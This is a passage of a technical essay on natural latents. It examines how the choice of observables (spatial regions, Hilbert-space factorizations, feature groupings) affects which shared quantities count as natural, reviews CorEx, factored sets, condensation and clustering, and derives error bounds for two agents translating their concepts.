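What the parts of a wooden chair share also depends on the direction of the cut, this time through spacetime. At any moment, its parts share a position and an orientation. Someone who knows the chair's shape and sees how one leg is placed can work out where the seat and the other legs are. Six numbers can describe the placement of a rigid object, however many molecules it contains. Wentworth makes this point with a water bottle in the interview, and allows up to six more numbers for the lid.

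If we compare the chair at moments days apart, the natural latent is its shape. We can see the shape at any moment, but if people often move the chair, we can't infer much about its position on Friday from its position on Monday. If the moments are only a second apart, the latent also includes the position, which is usually the same in both. If we instead follow two parts of the chair all week, they share the whole path that the chair took.

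These latents also depend on what we already know. Wentworth and Lorell treat the chair's shape as known when they call its placement natural over the parts. They also set aside small vibrations and the flow of heat, which nearby parts share. They consider this use of background information legitimate, but note that the choice of background can matter.

#### Is the variation a defect?

These latents don't contradict each other. The two cylinders share a pressure but not a temperature, so two people who compare different regions can find different latents and both be right. Wentworth and Lorell expect different parts of the world to have different natural latents.

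The variation can be useful. *The Plan* describes how to break a summary of an electronic circuit into separate wires and transistors by looking for components that are natural over different physical chunks. The same approach would divide the summary (P, T1, T2) into three quantities, because each is shared by a different set of regions. If we fix a list of small, well-separated cells of gas, we can also find the cylinders without already knowing about them, because two cells share two quantities if they are in the same cylinder and only one if they are not.

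The variation weakens the claim that many choices of regions agree. In these examples, the choices agree only within a body that is uniform in the relevant respect.

### Facts that no small part reveals

Regions can also be too small to reveal what they have in common. In a discussion of the theory, a commenter pointed out that a single atom doesn't show whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. A larger chunk or a fragment of DNA might. But perhaps no small chunk of a precisely engineered nanomachine reveals the machine's state. One appendage could be in the same position whether the machine is extracting resources or travelling quickly.

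The commenter suggested dividing the system by time instead of by space. Each frame of a three-dimensional video of a dog shows that it is a dog, so this fact is redundant over the frames even though it isn't redundant over the atoms. Likewise, if a nanomachine stays in one mode for several seconds, a complete snapshot at any moment in that period could reveal the mode. The commenter found this solution unambitious, because we seem able to recognize a dog from how its parts fit together at a single moment.

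#### Recovery from 2% of the parts

Someone working on the theory replied that neither standard form of redundancy suits this case. Strong redundancy is too strict because no single atom reveals the dog, and weak redundancy is too lenient because we could lose far more than one atom and still recognize the dog. They suggested an intermediate condition, that most random subsets containing 2% of the atoms reveal the dog. They hoped that the distribution of the atoms, given the latent, would then have to factor in some simple way, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does.

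The simple form of this idea fails because it is possible to hide a fact from every small subset and still reveal it to every slightly larger one. Let S be a bit that we want to hide, and let a, b and c be random bits. The XOR of two bits, written ⊕, is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Take the observables to be

X1 = (a, b), X2 = (a ⊕ S, c), X3 = (b ⊕ S, c ⊕ S).

Each observable alone tells us nothing about S, but any two determine it. With X1 and X2, for example, we compare a with a ⊕ S. Given S, the observables are still far from independent, because each pair shares one of the random bits. This is the same pattern as the three bits shared in pairs, and S has a mediation error of 3 bits.

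With 100 observables, 2% is two observables. We can use a new random bit for each of the 4,950 pairs, so that every pair reveals S but no single observable does. The mediation error of S is then 4,950 bits. Adding the random bits to the latent would remove this error, but most pairs of observables don't contain them.

According to the reply, this trick needs enormous observables. With 1,000 observables and subsets of 20, each observable would have to contain about 7 × 10^39 bits, one for each subset it belongs to. A reasonable limit on their size might therefore rescue the idea.

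A size limit alone doesn't prevent this kind of hiding. Adi Shamir published a more compact cryptographic method in 1979. The secret is the constant term of a random polynomial of degree 19, and each of the 1,000 observables is the polynomial's value at a different point, using arithmetic modulo the prime 1009. Any 20 values determine the polynomial, and so the secret, while any 19 leave every secret equally likely. Each observable contains only about 10 bits. The whole polynomial is a good latent in this example, though, because any 20 observables determine it and it determines all of them. A size limit might therefore still help if the proposal concerned the largest fact that small subsets reveal instead of every such fact.

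### How large and how far apart

Random subsets are good for redundancy because each samples the whole object, but they are bad for mediation because members of different subsets are mixed together in space. In the magnet of 100 by 100 spins, two separate random subsets of 200 spins each (2% of the total) have, on average, about 16 pairs of neighbours with one spin in each subset. At 0.023 bits per pair, these pairs alone contribute almost 0.4 bits of mediation error. Two compact blocks of about 200 spins in opposite corners would avoid nearly all of this error, and each would still reveal the overall direction.

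For a dog, compact blocks have to be large enough to contain something distinctive, such as a paw or some readable DNA. The right size and separation therefore depend on the fact we are interested in. Wentworth says in the interview that the result about nested shells concerns what happens in the limit and sets no particular distance. The shells can also have any shape, and don't have to be surfaces in spacetime.

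Local sensors don't guarantee local observables either. A thermocouple produces a voltage that depends on the temperature difference between two junctions, which can be metres apart. An electricity meter in one cupboard records the total use of a house. Both devices are local, but they measure the differences and sums that we hoped to exclude. We could describe only the device, but then the observable would be a voltage or a number on a dial, and we would still have to decide which distant regions to connect it with.

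Physicists also divide systems in ways that aren't spatial. In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) usually think of subsystems as lattice sites, but they note that subsystems can also be momentum modes, which are waves spread through the whole system.

### Where the spatial coordinates come from

The locality argument assumes that we already know which variables belong to which places. Quantum theory makes this assumption easy to see. The state of a quantum system is a vector in an abstract space called a Hilbert space, and an operator called the Hamiltonian determines the system's possible energies and how its state changes over time. This description doesn't specify the system's parts, so physicists also divide the Hilbert space into factors, one for each subsystem. Some researchers have asked whether the Hamiltonian could determine this division.

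Cotler and colleagues looked for divisions in which only a few subsystems interact directly with one another. They showed that most Hamiltonians have no such division, and they argue that when one exists, it is almost always the only one. Their proof assumes that at least one Hamiltonian has a unique division of this kind, and they found such Hamiltonians by computer for small chains of spins.

One exception is a quantum version of the row of spins. We can describe it by its spins, or by new variables that record whether each pair of neighbours agrees, plus the last spin. The interactions are local in both descriptions.

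The natural latent of a non-quantum row of spins can depend on which variables we use to describe the row. Suppose the row has 100 spins and neighbours agree 99.99% of the time. The first ten spins and the last ten share 0.93 bits, because almost the whole row usually points the same way. If we instead describe the row by whether each of the 99 neighbouring pairs agrees, plus the last spin, all 100 variables are independent, so the natural latent is a constant. The energy is a sum of local terms in both descriptions, so a preference for local interactions doesn't tell us which one to use.

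Cotler and colleagues suggest that we prefer local divisions because localized observers need them. In a division with nonlocal interactions, an observer who started in a few subsystems would soon spread across many. They add that even local interactions may not be enough to prevent this if they are too chaotic.

*Quantum Mereology* (Carroll and Singh, 2020) uses a different standard to separate a system from its environment. It looks for a division in which the system behaves almost classically, with certain states that remain fairly stable as the environment interacts with them. More than one division might meet this standard. *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* (Adil, Rudolph and colleagues, 2024) starts with a fixed Hamiltonian and searches for divisions, potentially several, that have almost classical subsystems.

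#### Stoica's objection

The physicist Cristi Stoica argues that no rule that uses only the Hamiltonian can pick out a single division. If a rule selected one, we could transform the Hilbert space in a way that changes the division but not the Hamiltonian. The new division would have the same relation to the Hamiltonian as the old one, so the rule could not select one over the other. Swapping B and N1 in the three-bit example led to the same problem.

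Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, calculates how many numbers are needed, beyond the Hamiltonian, to fix a division into subsystems. For ten two-level quantum systems, describing the transformations that preserve the Hamiltonian takes at least 1,024 continuous parameters, but describing those that preserve a given division takes only 31. Fixing the division therefore takes at least 993 more numbers, and this figure grows exponentially with the number of systems.

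*3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (Stoica, 2021) argues that adding the state to the rule doesn't solve the problem. The passage of time is itself a transformation that preserves the Hamiltonian, so a rule that uses only the Hamiltonian and the current state would select a division that changes along with the state. Relative to that division, the world would look the same at all times.

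Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025) argue in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* that Stoica and Cotler and colleagues mean different things by "unique". Cotler and colleagues count two divisions as equivalent if the Hamiltonian has the same form in both, while Stoica counts them as distinct. Soulas and colleagues prefer the first approach and also construct a rule that uses the Hamiltonian and the state to select a single division.

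Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replies that this rule fixes in advance how entangled the subsystems are. Experiments show that entanglement, a quantum form of dependence, changes over time. The rule must therefore contradict those experiments, be applied at one special moment, or include values that change on an exact schedule. Stoica argues that the last two options amount to choosing the division by hand.

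Even a unique division of this kind might not correspond to regions of space. Soulas and colleagues point out that a rule against interactions among many subsystems at once still allows two subsystems to interact at any distance. A row of spins would satisfy the rule even if each spin also interacted directly with the one a thousand places away. Newtonian gravity satisfies it too, because it acts between pairs of bodies at any distance.

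We can still use spatial regions as observables. Stoica notes that physicists have in practice inferred the division into subsystems from experiments. The locality argument can rely on those experiments too, but it then takes the spatial division as an observed fact about our world rather than deriving it from the dynamics.

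## Methods for finding the observables instead of assuming them

Locality rules out some choices of observables but leaves many open. Several researchers have tried to infer the right variables from the data instead of choosing them in advance.

### The doughnut puzzle

Rimon, a reader of Wentworth and Lorell, describes an office that gets three boxes of doughnuts every day. Someone takes one doughnut from each box and labels them X1, X2 and X3. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. Rimon asks whether the extra link between X1 and X2 means there is no natural latent, even though all three boxes share a size ratio.

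The ratios have to vary from day to day, because doughnuts drawn at known ratios would be independent. One doughnut also reveals little about a ratio, just as one flip reveals little about a coin. We can avoid this problem by supposing that each box contains only one kind of doughnut. Let S be the size in all three boxes, F the flavour in the first two and G the flavour in the third, where S, F and G are independent fair bits:

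X1 = (S, F), X2 = (S, F), X3 = (S, G).

The largest redund is S, but it leaves a mediation error of one bit because the first two doughnuts also share F. Adding F to the latent removes that error but creates a redundancy error of one bit, because the third doughnut doesn't reveal F. The three doughnuts therefore have no exact natural latent.

Another reader suggested splitting each doughnut into its size and its flavour. The three sizes then have S as their natural latent, and the three flavours have none. But the same reader worried that this kind of search would find an "abstraction" in any collection. A good method should find the concept of a tree when given 1,000 trees, but nothing when given 200 each of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and continental-philosophy papers. Because almost everything is slightly correlated, some way of splitting even those mixed items would probably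 produce a latent.

This worry is exaggerated for exact latents, because picking one feature of each item coarsens the items, and coarsening can't add anything to what they have in common. The worry is justified for approximate latents. Suppose the feature we pick for each item has a one in a thousand chance of being present, so its entropy is 0.011 bits. If the items are independent and we use the first item's feature as the latent, the mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is at most 0.011 bits, so unrelated items appear to have an excellent latent.

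The reader suggested checking how much of the items' entropy the chosen features include, which would expose this trick. Dividing the error by the latent's entropy would also expose it, since the result here is 100%.

### Searching over ways to divide the data

Rimon thought the doughnut data was just divided badly, and proposed a general search. A program would try every way of selecting data and dividing it into chunks, find the natural latent over each set of chunks, and keep the latents that score highest on some measure of usefulness. Rimon hoped to show that many different agents would have reason to run such a search.

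The proposal does not specify which chunks to allow or how to measure usefulness. If a chunk can be any function of the data, every function is a natural latent over some pair of chunks, as we saw with recoding. If we instead fix a list of features, the search is finite but can be very long. There are 877 ways to select and divide the six doughnut features, including trivial ones, and there would be about 475 trillion ways with twenty features.

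The answer can also depend on how usefulness is measured. One measure is the latent's entropy. Another is the amount of dependence the latent explains, which for an exact natural latent is its entropy multiplied by one less than the number of chunks.

| Chunks | Natural latent | Entropy | Dependence explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three sizes | Size | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| The first two flavours | Flavour | 1 bit | 1 bit |
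| The first two doughnuts, whole | Size and flavour | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Entropy favours the whole doughnuts, while the second measure gives a tie. A fourth box with doughnuts of the same size but a new flavour would break the tie in favour of size.

### Correlation Explanation

Researchers in machine learning had already built a practical search of this kind. In *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) introduced an algorithm, CorEx, that sorts variables into groups and finds a latent for each group at the same time. It looks for latents that explain as much dependence as possible. For a latent Y over variables X1, ..., Xn, the amount explained is

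I(X1; Y) + ... + I(Xn; Y) − I(X1, ..., Xn; Y).

This is the reduction in mediation error when we replace a constant latent with Y. The search works as follows:

1. The user sets the number of latents and how many values each can take. The program connects every variable to every latent with a random strength.
2. It estimates how much information each variable shares with each latent.
3. It shifts each variable's connections toward the latent with which that variable shares the most information.
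4. It recalculates the latents from the variables connected to them, then repeats the process from step 2 until little changes.

Each variable ends up in one group. The program can then treat the latents as new data and group them too, producing a hierarchy. The user only has to allow enough latents, because the program leaves spare ones unused. In one test, Ver Steeg and Galstyan allowed ten latents for data with five true groups, and the program found exactly those five within 50 rounds. However, the program can get stuck on a solution that is not the best one.

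Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran CorEx on a personality survey in which about ten thousand people had rated how well fifty statements described them. CorEx sorted the statements into five groups that exactly matched the "big five" personality traits. None of the standard methods they tried did this, even with the number of groups set to five. However, psychologists had written each statement to measure one of the five traits, so CorEx recovered a division that they had built into the survey.

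Data preparation can affect which latents a method finds. In an experiment with messages from online discussion groups, some latents identified individual authors because an automatic filter had failed to remove the long quotations in their signatures. A better filter would have eliminated that source of correlation.

*Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (2017) describes later uses in which CorEx found factors related to industry sectors in monthly stock returns, and gene clusters that matched known biology better than those from standard approaches. In both cases, the list of variables came with the data. Ver Steeg and Galstyan expected CorEx to do relatively poorly on images unless someone also built in general assumptions about vision.

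#### CorEx and natural latents

CorEx does not require a latent to be recoverable from each variable in its group, so it can find latents that fail strong redundancy. On the doughnuts, the best possible results under its objective are:

| Variables supplied | Values per latent | Best latents | Dependence explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three whole doughnuts | 2 | Size | 2 of 3 bits |
| Three whole doughnuts | 4 | Size and first flavour, together | 3 of 3 bits |
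| Six separate features | 2 | Size; first flavour | 3 of 3 bits |

The second row explains everything, but the third doughnut doesn't reveal the first flavour. Only the last row gives size and flavour as separate latents, and in that row someone has already split the doughnuts.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* derives a closely related score that also accounts for redundancy. If a latent is a function of the data and has a fixed entropy, both the mediation error and the total redundancy error fall as the sum of I(Xi; Λ) over the observables rises. We can therefore search for the latent with the highest sum at each level of entropy. This makes it easier to find a natural latent over a given list of observables, but we still have to supply the list.

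### Making the division itself the object of inference

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed methods for inferring causes from statistics. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, points out that these methods rely heavily on being given "a collection of variables" in advance. Someone could therefore apply the methods correctly to the wrong variables.

Garrabrant starts instead with a finite set of possible worlds and their probabilities. A factorization of this set is a list of questions, called factors, each with at least two possible answers, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one world. Four worlds have four factorizations. Three of them consist of two yes-or-no questions, and the fourth, the trivial factorization, has only one question, which is which world is the actual one. Eight worlds have 1,681 factorizations, and sixteen have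 over 180 billion. If the number of worlds is prime, only the trivial factorization exists.

#### Why green is more basic than grue

Garrabrant uses independence to choose between factorizations. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. We can borrow Goodman's term and call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" otherwise. Any two of number, colour and grueness determine the third, so we can't tell from logic alone which two are basic.

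Now suppose that the symbol is 1 with probability 0.2 and, independently, green with probability 0.1. Grueness depends on number, because a 1 is grue 90% of the time and a 0 only 10%. It also depends on colour, because a green symbol is grue 80% of the time and a blue one 20%. Number and colour are therefore the only independent pair.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Garrabrant's method assumes that independent variables have histories with no factor in common. Since colour and grueness together determine number, every factor in number's history must also be in the history of colour or grueness. Number and colour are independent, so none of these factors can be in colour's history, and all of them must be in grueness's. By the same reasoning, grueness's history also contains colour's. Number and colour are therefore more basic, and grueness is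 derived from them.

This is progress, because the argument would give the same answer to someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen. But it depends on the probabilities being unequal. If all four symbols are equally likely, every pair of the three variables is independent, so nothing distinguishes grueness from colour. Similarly, the eight states of three fair bits can be factored into three yes-or-no questions in 840 ways, and because the states are equally likely, all 840 fit the distribution equally well.

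#### What factored sets take as given

We still need to decide which worlds are distinct. Someone who can't tell a green 0 from a green 1 distinguishes only three worlds, and a set of three has only the trivial factorization. Garrabrant allows a model to include distinctions that are missing from the data, but this increases the number of possible models. Garrabrant left open whether a program could always determine from a list of independences which variables are more basic.

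*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) developed the approach further, aiming to handle data such as the pixels of an image, where the variables of interest, such as object positions, can be any functions of the pixels. Causal graphs have trouble with such functions. Suppose Y is the average of several measurements and Z is a noisy copy of Y. Once we know Y, the measurements add no information about Z, and once we know the measurements, Y adds none. Under the rules for causal graphs, these two facts would make Z independent of both the measurements and the average, which is false.

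Factored space models avoid this problem by treating functions of variables the same way as the variables themselves. However, Garrabrant and colleagues note that every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor and may have many others, so we need another criterion for choosing one.

Factored sets also fit poorly with natural latents because, as with independent component analysis, using the independent factors as observables would leave only a constant as the latent. In the doughnut example, the factors are S, F and G, and the observables are combinations of them. Factored sets could therefore find S, F and G, but we would still have to say which combinations count as doughnuts.

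### Condensation

In 2025, Sam Eisenstat proposed a theory of concepts called condensation, which uses many latents at once and labels each with the observables it helps to determine. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, explains it with an imagined information desk, where clerks answer visitors' questions by consulting notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text.

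If everything were in one notebook, the clerk would have to fetch all of it for even the simplest question. But giving each question its own notebook would duplicate any information that several questions need. Information about differential equations, for example, should go in a notebook tagged with both fluid mechanics and population dynamics.

The notebooks are latents and the questions are observables. The score of a set of observables is the total entropy of all the latents that help determine any of them. We calculate each latent's entropy given the latents that help determine all the same observables and at least one more. This score is never lower than the joint entropy of the observables. If the two are equal for every set of observables, the latents form a perfect condensation.

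The doughnuts have a perfect condensation without splitting. We tag S with all three doughnuts, F with the first two and G with the third.

| Doughnuts requested | Latents needed | Cost | Joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | S, F | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Third | S, G | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| First and second | S, F | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| First and third | S, F, G | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The example of three bits shared in pairs also has a perfect condensation, in which each bit is tagged with the two observables that contain it. Neither example has a strong natural latent, which would have to be present in every observable. In a condensation, each latent only has to be present in the observables it is tagged with.

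Some data still has no perfect condensation. In the example of two coin tosses and a bit that compares them, no two observables share information, so each latent would have to be used for just one observable. Three such latents would take 3 bits in total, but the observables have a joint entropy of only 2 bits.

#### Which latents are unique

*Condensation* also describes Eisenstat's theorem that different good condensations of the same observables have closely matching latents. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, if two condensations are perfect, each latent combined with all the latents above it contains the same information in both. The uniqueness theorem for natural latents is the special case where one latent serves all the observables and any other latent serves only one.

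The theorem guarantees only the combination, so in the doughnut example condensation identifies size, and size together with flavour, but not flavour alone. We could replace F with a grue-like bit that is 1 if the first doughnut is big and chocolate or small and vanilla, and 0 otherwise. We can recover F from this bit once we know S, and the costs stay the same.

*A summary of Condensation* also applies the theory to 36 points that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A model with separate latents for the groups and clusters scores much better on most sets of points than one that generates all the points from a single large latent. The first model's score isn't perfect, because a few points aren't enough to determine the exact centre of their cluster.

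In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat discusses cases where latents match less neatly. One is a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. Two people might summarize the walk by its position at different sets of times. Eisenstat expects each latent in one summary to be roughly determined by a few latents in the other, with no exact pairing. Magnets near their critical temperature raise a similar problem, and Eisenstat suspects that many visual scenes won't meet the strongest conditions for uniqueness.

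#### Who chooses the questions?

Condensation takes the list of observables as given, and its supporters acknowledge this. *Condensation* explains that Eisenstat calls the observables "given variables" because dividing our observations into variables already imposes a conceptual framework. The review suggests treating them as questions that interest us, which is a reasonable way to justify a list but makes the latents depend on our interests.

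### Do dogs survive a change of axes?

Clustering suggests a different approach, in which we accept that people choose different variables and look for categories that survive those differences. If each animal is a point in a space with one axis for every property we might measure, dogs form a cluster. Wentworth and Lorell find two natural latents here. One is whether an animal is a dog, which is natural over the animal's different properties. The other is the general properties of dogs, which are natural over large samples of dogs. They expect the first latent to survive most changes of axes, such as a switch from genome to fur or bark.

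Natural latents have a clear advantage over ordinary clustering because they don't depend on the units of measurement. Suppose four animals have every combination of short or long ears (5 or 15 cm) and short or long tails (10 or 40 cm). The common k-means method divides points into groups with the smallest total squared distance from the group centres. The total is 100 if we group the animals by tail and 900 if we group them by ears, so k-means groups them by tail. If we record ears in millimetres and tails in centimetres, the totals become 10,000 and 900, and k-means groups them by ears. The natural latent over ears and tails is constant in both cases, because ear length and tail length are independent among these animals, so it gives no reason to divide them into two kinds.

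Changing which properties we measure is a more serious problem. Fur and barking indicate whether an animal is a dog, while a collar and a microchip indicate whether it is a pet. If being a dog and being a pet are independent, the first two properties have one natural latent, the last two have another, and all four together have none. CorEx and condensation can represent both categories by giving each its own latent. But to say that "dog" is the more robust category, we would have to count how many properties indicate it, and anyone can add more properties that indicate whether an animal is a pet.

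#### Defining dogs by the properties of dogs

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their account looks circular, since the general properties of dogs depend on which animals count as dogs, which in turn depends on those properties. They reply that all clustering has this problem, and that standard algorithms deal with it by guessing the properties of each cluster, assigning animals to clusters, recalculating the properties, and repeating the last two steps until nothing changes. Different starting guesses can lead to different results, as with ears and tails, where both groupings are stable. Wentworth and Lorell expect fairly few stable results, with most of the clusters the same in each.

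One reader objected that this explanation starts from the conclusion that dogs are things and works backwards. The reader preferred the example of thermodynamics, where the observation that heat moves things came first and the abstractions came later.

The algorithm partly answers this objection, since it can find the dog cluster without a predefined dog category. But its data is a table with one row for each animal and one column for each property. To build that table, someone must already have divided the world into individual animals, which is a large part of deciding that dogs are things.

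### Is the choice gone, or only moved?

None of these methods removes the choice completely, but they move it to different places.

| Method | What it finds | What someone must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Search over chunks | Chunks and their latents | Allowed chunks and a measure of usefulness |
| CorEx | Groups and their latents | Variables, a maximum number of latents and their size |
| Factored sets | Independent factors | Distinguishable worlds and their probabilities |
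| Condensation | Latents and the observables they serve | Observables, or questions of interest |
| Clustering | Categories and their members | Individual things and a typical range of properties |

Moving the choice to the raw data can still be worthwhile. Fifty survey answers are easier to agree on than a theory of personality, and people who disagree about objects might agree about pixels. The methods differ in how much the choice of raw data affects the result. We can test this by recording the same doughnuts in different ways.

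Suppose we start with the six separate features and record the third flavour three more times. If we allow CorEx only one two-valued latent, its best choice changes from size, which explained 2 bits, to the third flavour, which now explains 3 bits. Condensation is more stable. G now serves four observables instead of one, but S and F stay the same. The extra records don't affect factored sets, because the set of possible worlds stays the same.

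If we record the grue-like bit instead of the flavour for the first two doughnuts, the result of condensation changes too. Condensation then gives the grue-like bit as a latent, because that bit is now one of the questions on the list. Factored sets can still identify size and flavour as more basic, provided the probabilities are unequal.

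## Two agents who divide the world differently

If no method determines which observables are right, two agents could describe the same world using different ones. The theory was meant to establish when such agents can still translate between their concepts. Its guarantee holds under many differences in how they group the data, but it is weaker when they have different sensors and can fail when their predictions differ.

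### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob have each built a model of the same world. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of two observables, X1 and X2. They also assume that Alice's latent ΛA and Bob's latent ΛB each mediate between X1 and X2. Alice knows nothing else about ΛB, and Bob's model could be a neural network that looks nothing like hers.

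Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that ΛA is a function of ΛB if and only if ΛA is a natural latent over X1 and X2.

The "if" part follows from the opening section, because a natural latent is a function of every mediator. For the "only if" part, Alice's guarantee must hold for every latent Bob could use. X1 always mediates between X1 and X2, so Bob could use X1, and ΛA must be a function of X1. Bob could use X2 instead, so ΛA must also be a function of X2. ΛA is therefore a redund, and since it is a mediator by assumption, it is a natural latent.

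We can't drop the assumption that ΛA mediates. A constant is a function of anything Bob could choose, but it is a natural latent only if X1 and X2 are independent.

The proof also works in the approximate case. If Alice wants at most ε bits of ΛA to remain uncertain given any exact mediator, then the redundancy error of ΛA must be at most ε for each observable.

With three or more observables, a single one may not mediate between the rest, but all except one always do. Bob could use any such set as his latent, so ΛA must be recoverable when any one observable is missing, which is weak redundancy. For finite observables, exact weak redundancy is also enough. Given ΛB, the observables are independent, so we can get from any possible combination of their values to any other by changing one observable at a time. No step changes ΛA, because the unchanged observables determine it. ΛB therefore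 determines ΛA.

### When Bob groups the data differently

Now suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about a list of elementary variables but group them into different blocks.

If Bob's grouping refines Alice's, the guarantee still holds, because merging blocks never raises the mediation error. For example, if Bob treats every flip of a coin as a separate observable, his latent also mediates between Alice's two halves of the run.

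If Bob's grouping is coarser than Alice's, the guarantee can fail in two ways. Bob might put all the data in one block, so that even a constant latent mediates. Or ΛA might be natural only in the weak sense. In the example of three bits shared in pairs, Bob can merge two observables and use a latent that leaves out one of Alice's bits. But if ΛA is natural in the strong sense and Bob has at least two blocks, the guarantee still holds, because each block contains at least one of Alice's observables and so determines ΛA.

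Even if Alice has a strong natural latent, she may be unable to recover it from Bob's latent when his grouping cuts across hers. Suppose Alice divides a container of ideal gas into its left and right halves and finds that temperature is the natural latent. Bob instead puts the positions of all the molecules in one observable and their velocities in the other. If we ignore gravity, the positions and velocities in an ideal gas at equilibrium are independent, so Bob can use a constant as his latent. Alice can't recover the temperature from a constant, even though she and Bob agree about the probability of every state of the gas.

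#### One pair of regions is enough

The proof needs much less than a shared grouping. Let R1 and R2 be two separate sets of variables. If ΛB mediates between R1 and R2, and each of them determines ΛA, we can apply the theorem with R1 and R2 as the observables. ΛA is then a function of ΛB. In the approximate case,

H(ΛA | ΛB) ≤ I(R1; R2 | ΛB) + H(ΛA | R1) + H(ΛA | R2).

R1 and R2 don't have to be blocks in either grouping, and they can leave out most of the data. Bob's latent mediates between any part of one of his blocks and any part of another, so it is enough for two of his blocks to each contain a region that determines ΛA.

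If Bob has exactly two blocks, his latent is guaranteed to contain ΛA only if both blocks determine ΛA, because he could use either block as his latent. This condition doesn't depend on how Alice groups the observables. If it fails, Bob's latent might still happen to contain ΛA.

If any small part of the data is enough to determine a latent, the guarantee therefore holds for most or all ways of dividing the data in two. Suppose ten thermometers sit in a tank of water, and each gives the water's temperature to the precision that Alice wants. There are 511 ways to divide the ten readings into two blocks, and the guarantee holds for all of them. If any three readings were enough to determine the temperature but two were not, the guarantee would hold for the 456 splits with at least three readings on each side and fail for the other 55. If Bob treated the ten readings as separate observables,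 his latent would mediate between the two blocks in all 511 splits, so Alice could choose any of them.

Bob's division of the gas avoids this result because it splits each molecule's variables between blocks. One block contains only positions, and no collection of positions is enough to determine the temperature, so that block contains no suitable region.

### When each agent has a different sensor

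Alice and Bob might also see different data. Suppose two noisy sensors measure the same thing, and Alice sees only the first reading, X1, while Bob sees only the second, X2. Let r1 = I(Λ; X2 | X1) and r2 = I(Λ; X1 | X2) be their stochastic redundancy errors. Each error is the amount of information that Alice or Bob would gain about the latent Λ from the other's reading.

The size of these errors depends on how much information it takes to explain the correlation between the readings. Wyner's common information, C, is the smallest amount of information about the two readings that an exact mediator can carry:

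C(X1; X2) = the minimum of I(Λ; X1, X2) over all latents with I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0.

#### The sum rule

Let m be the mediation error, I(X1; X2 | Λ). The information that both readings give about Λ consists of what Bob's reading gives plus what Alice's adds:

I(Λ; X1, X2) = I(Λ; X2) + r2.

We can also split the information that X1 and Λ together give about X2 in two ways, depending on which comes first:

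I(X1; X2) + r1 = I(Λ; X2) + m.

Combining the two equations to remove I(Λ; X2) gives the sum rule:

r1 + r2 = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + m.

For an exact mediator, m is zero and I(Λ; X1, X2) is at least C. By the identity we used earlier to compare groupings, the two redundancy errors then add up to at least C − I(X1; X2).

#### Two readings with a correlation of 0.8

Suppose the readings are standard Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.8. They share 0.737 bits. *Wyner's Common Information* (2013) gives a simple mediator, a hidden standard Gaussian variable W, with

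X1 = √0.8 W + √0.2 N1 and X2 = √0.8 W + √0.2 N2,

where N1 and N2 are independent standard Gaussian noise. W carries ½ log2(1.8/0.2) = 1.585 bits about the readings.

The same paper proves that no mediator can carry less. Let D1 and D2 be the average variances of X1 and X2 remaining once we know the latent. Given the latent, the readings are independent, so the remaining variance of their difference is D1 + D2. This can't exceed the difference's original variance, 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so the product of D1 and D2 is at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The corresponding quantity before we know the latent is the determinant of the pair's covariance matrix, 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For given variances, Gaussian variables have the most entropy, so the latent must supply at least ½ log2(0.36/0.04) = 1.585 bits.

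By the sum rule, the redundancy errors of W add up to 1.585 − 0.737 = 0.848 bits, or 0.424 bits for each person. Explaining the correlation takes more than twice as much information as the readings share, and someone with only one reading cannot recover all of that information.

More accurate sensors bring this error closer to the half-bit limit we found for long runs of coin flips. If the readings are exactly equal, the error drops to zero, because either reading can then serve as the latent.

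#### The error floor

Alice and Bob can reduce the redundancy error by leaving some of the correlation unexplained. For a given mediation error, the sum rule implies that the latent with the least information about the readings also has the smallest total redundancy error. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (Sula and Gastpar, 2019) gives this minimum information for each mediation error.

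Let α be the correlation that remains between the readings given the latent, so that m = −½ log2(1 − α²). If the original correlation is ρ, their formula and the sum rule give each person a redundancy error of

½ log2((1 + ρ)/(1 + α)).

A latent can favour one person over the other, but the average of their errors can't be lower than this. With a correlation of 0.8, the best choices are:

| Correlation left unexplained | Mediation error | Redundancy error per person |
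|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.424 |
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.292 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.181 |
| 0.444 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.6 | 0.322 | 0.085 |
| 0.8 (constant latent) | 0.737 | 0 |

The redundancy error falls fastest when the latent first starts to leave shared information unexplained. Leaving 4% unexplained cuts the error by almost a third. But no latent can keep all three errors below 0.159 bits. This bound is reached at α = ρ/(1 + ρ), where the two kinds of error are equal.

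As we saw in the opening section, the floor becomes small relative to the shared information when the readings are almost identical. It is relatively much larger when they are weakly correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, the floor is 0.020 bits and the readings share only 0.029 bits, so the error is about two-thirds as large as all the information the latent could explain.

#### Losing shared components one at a time

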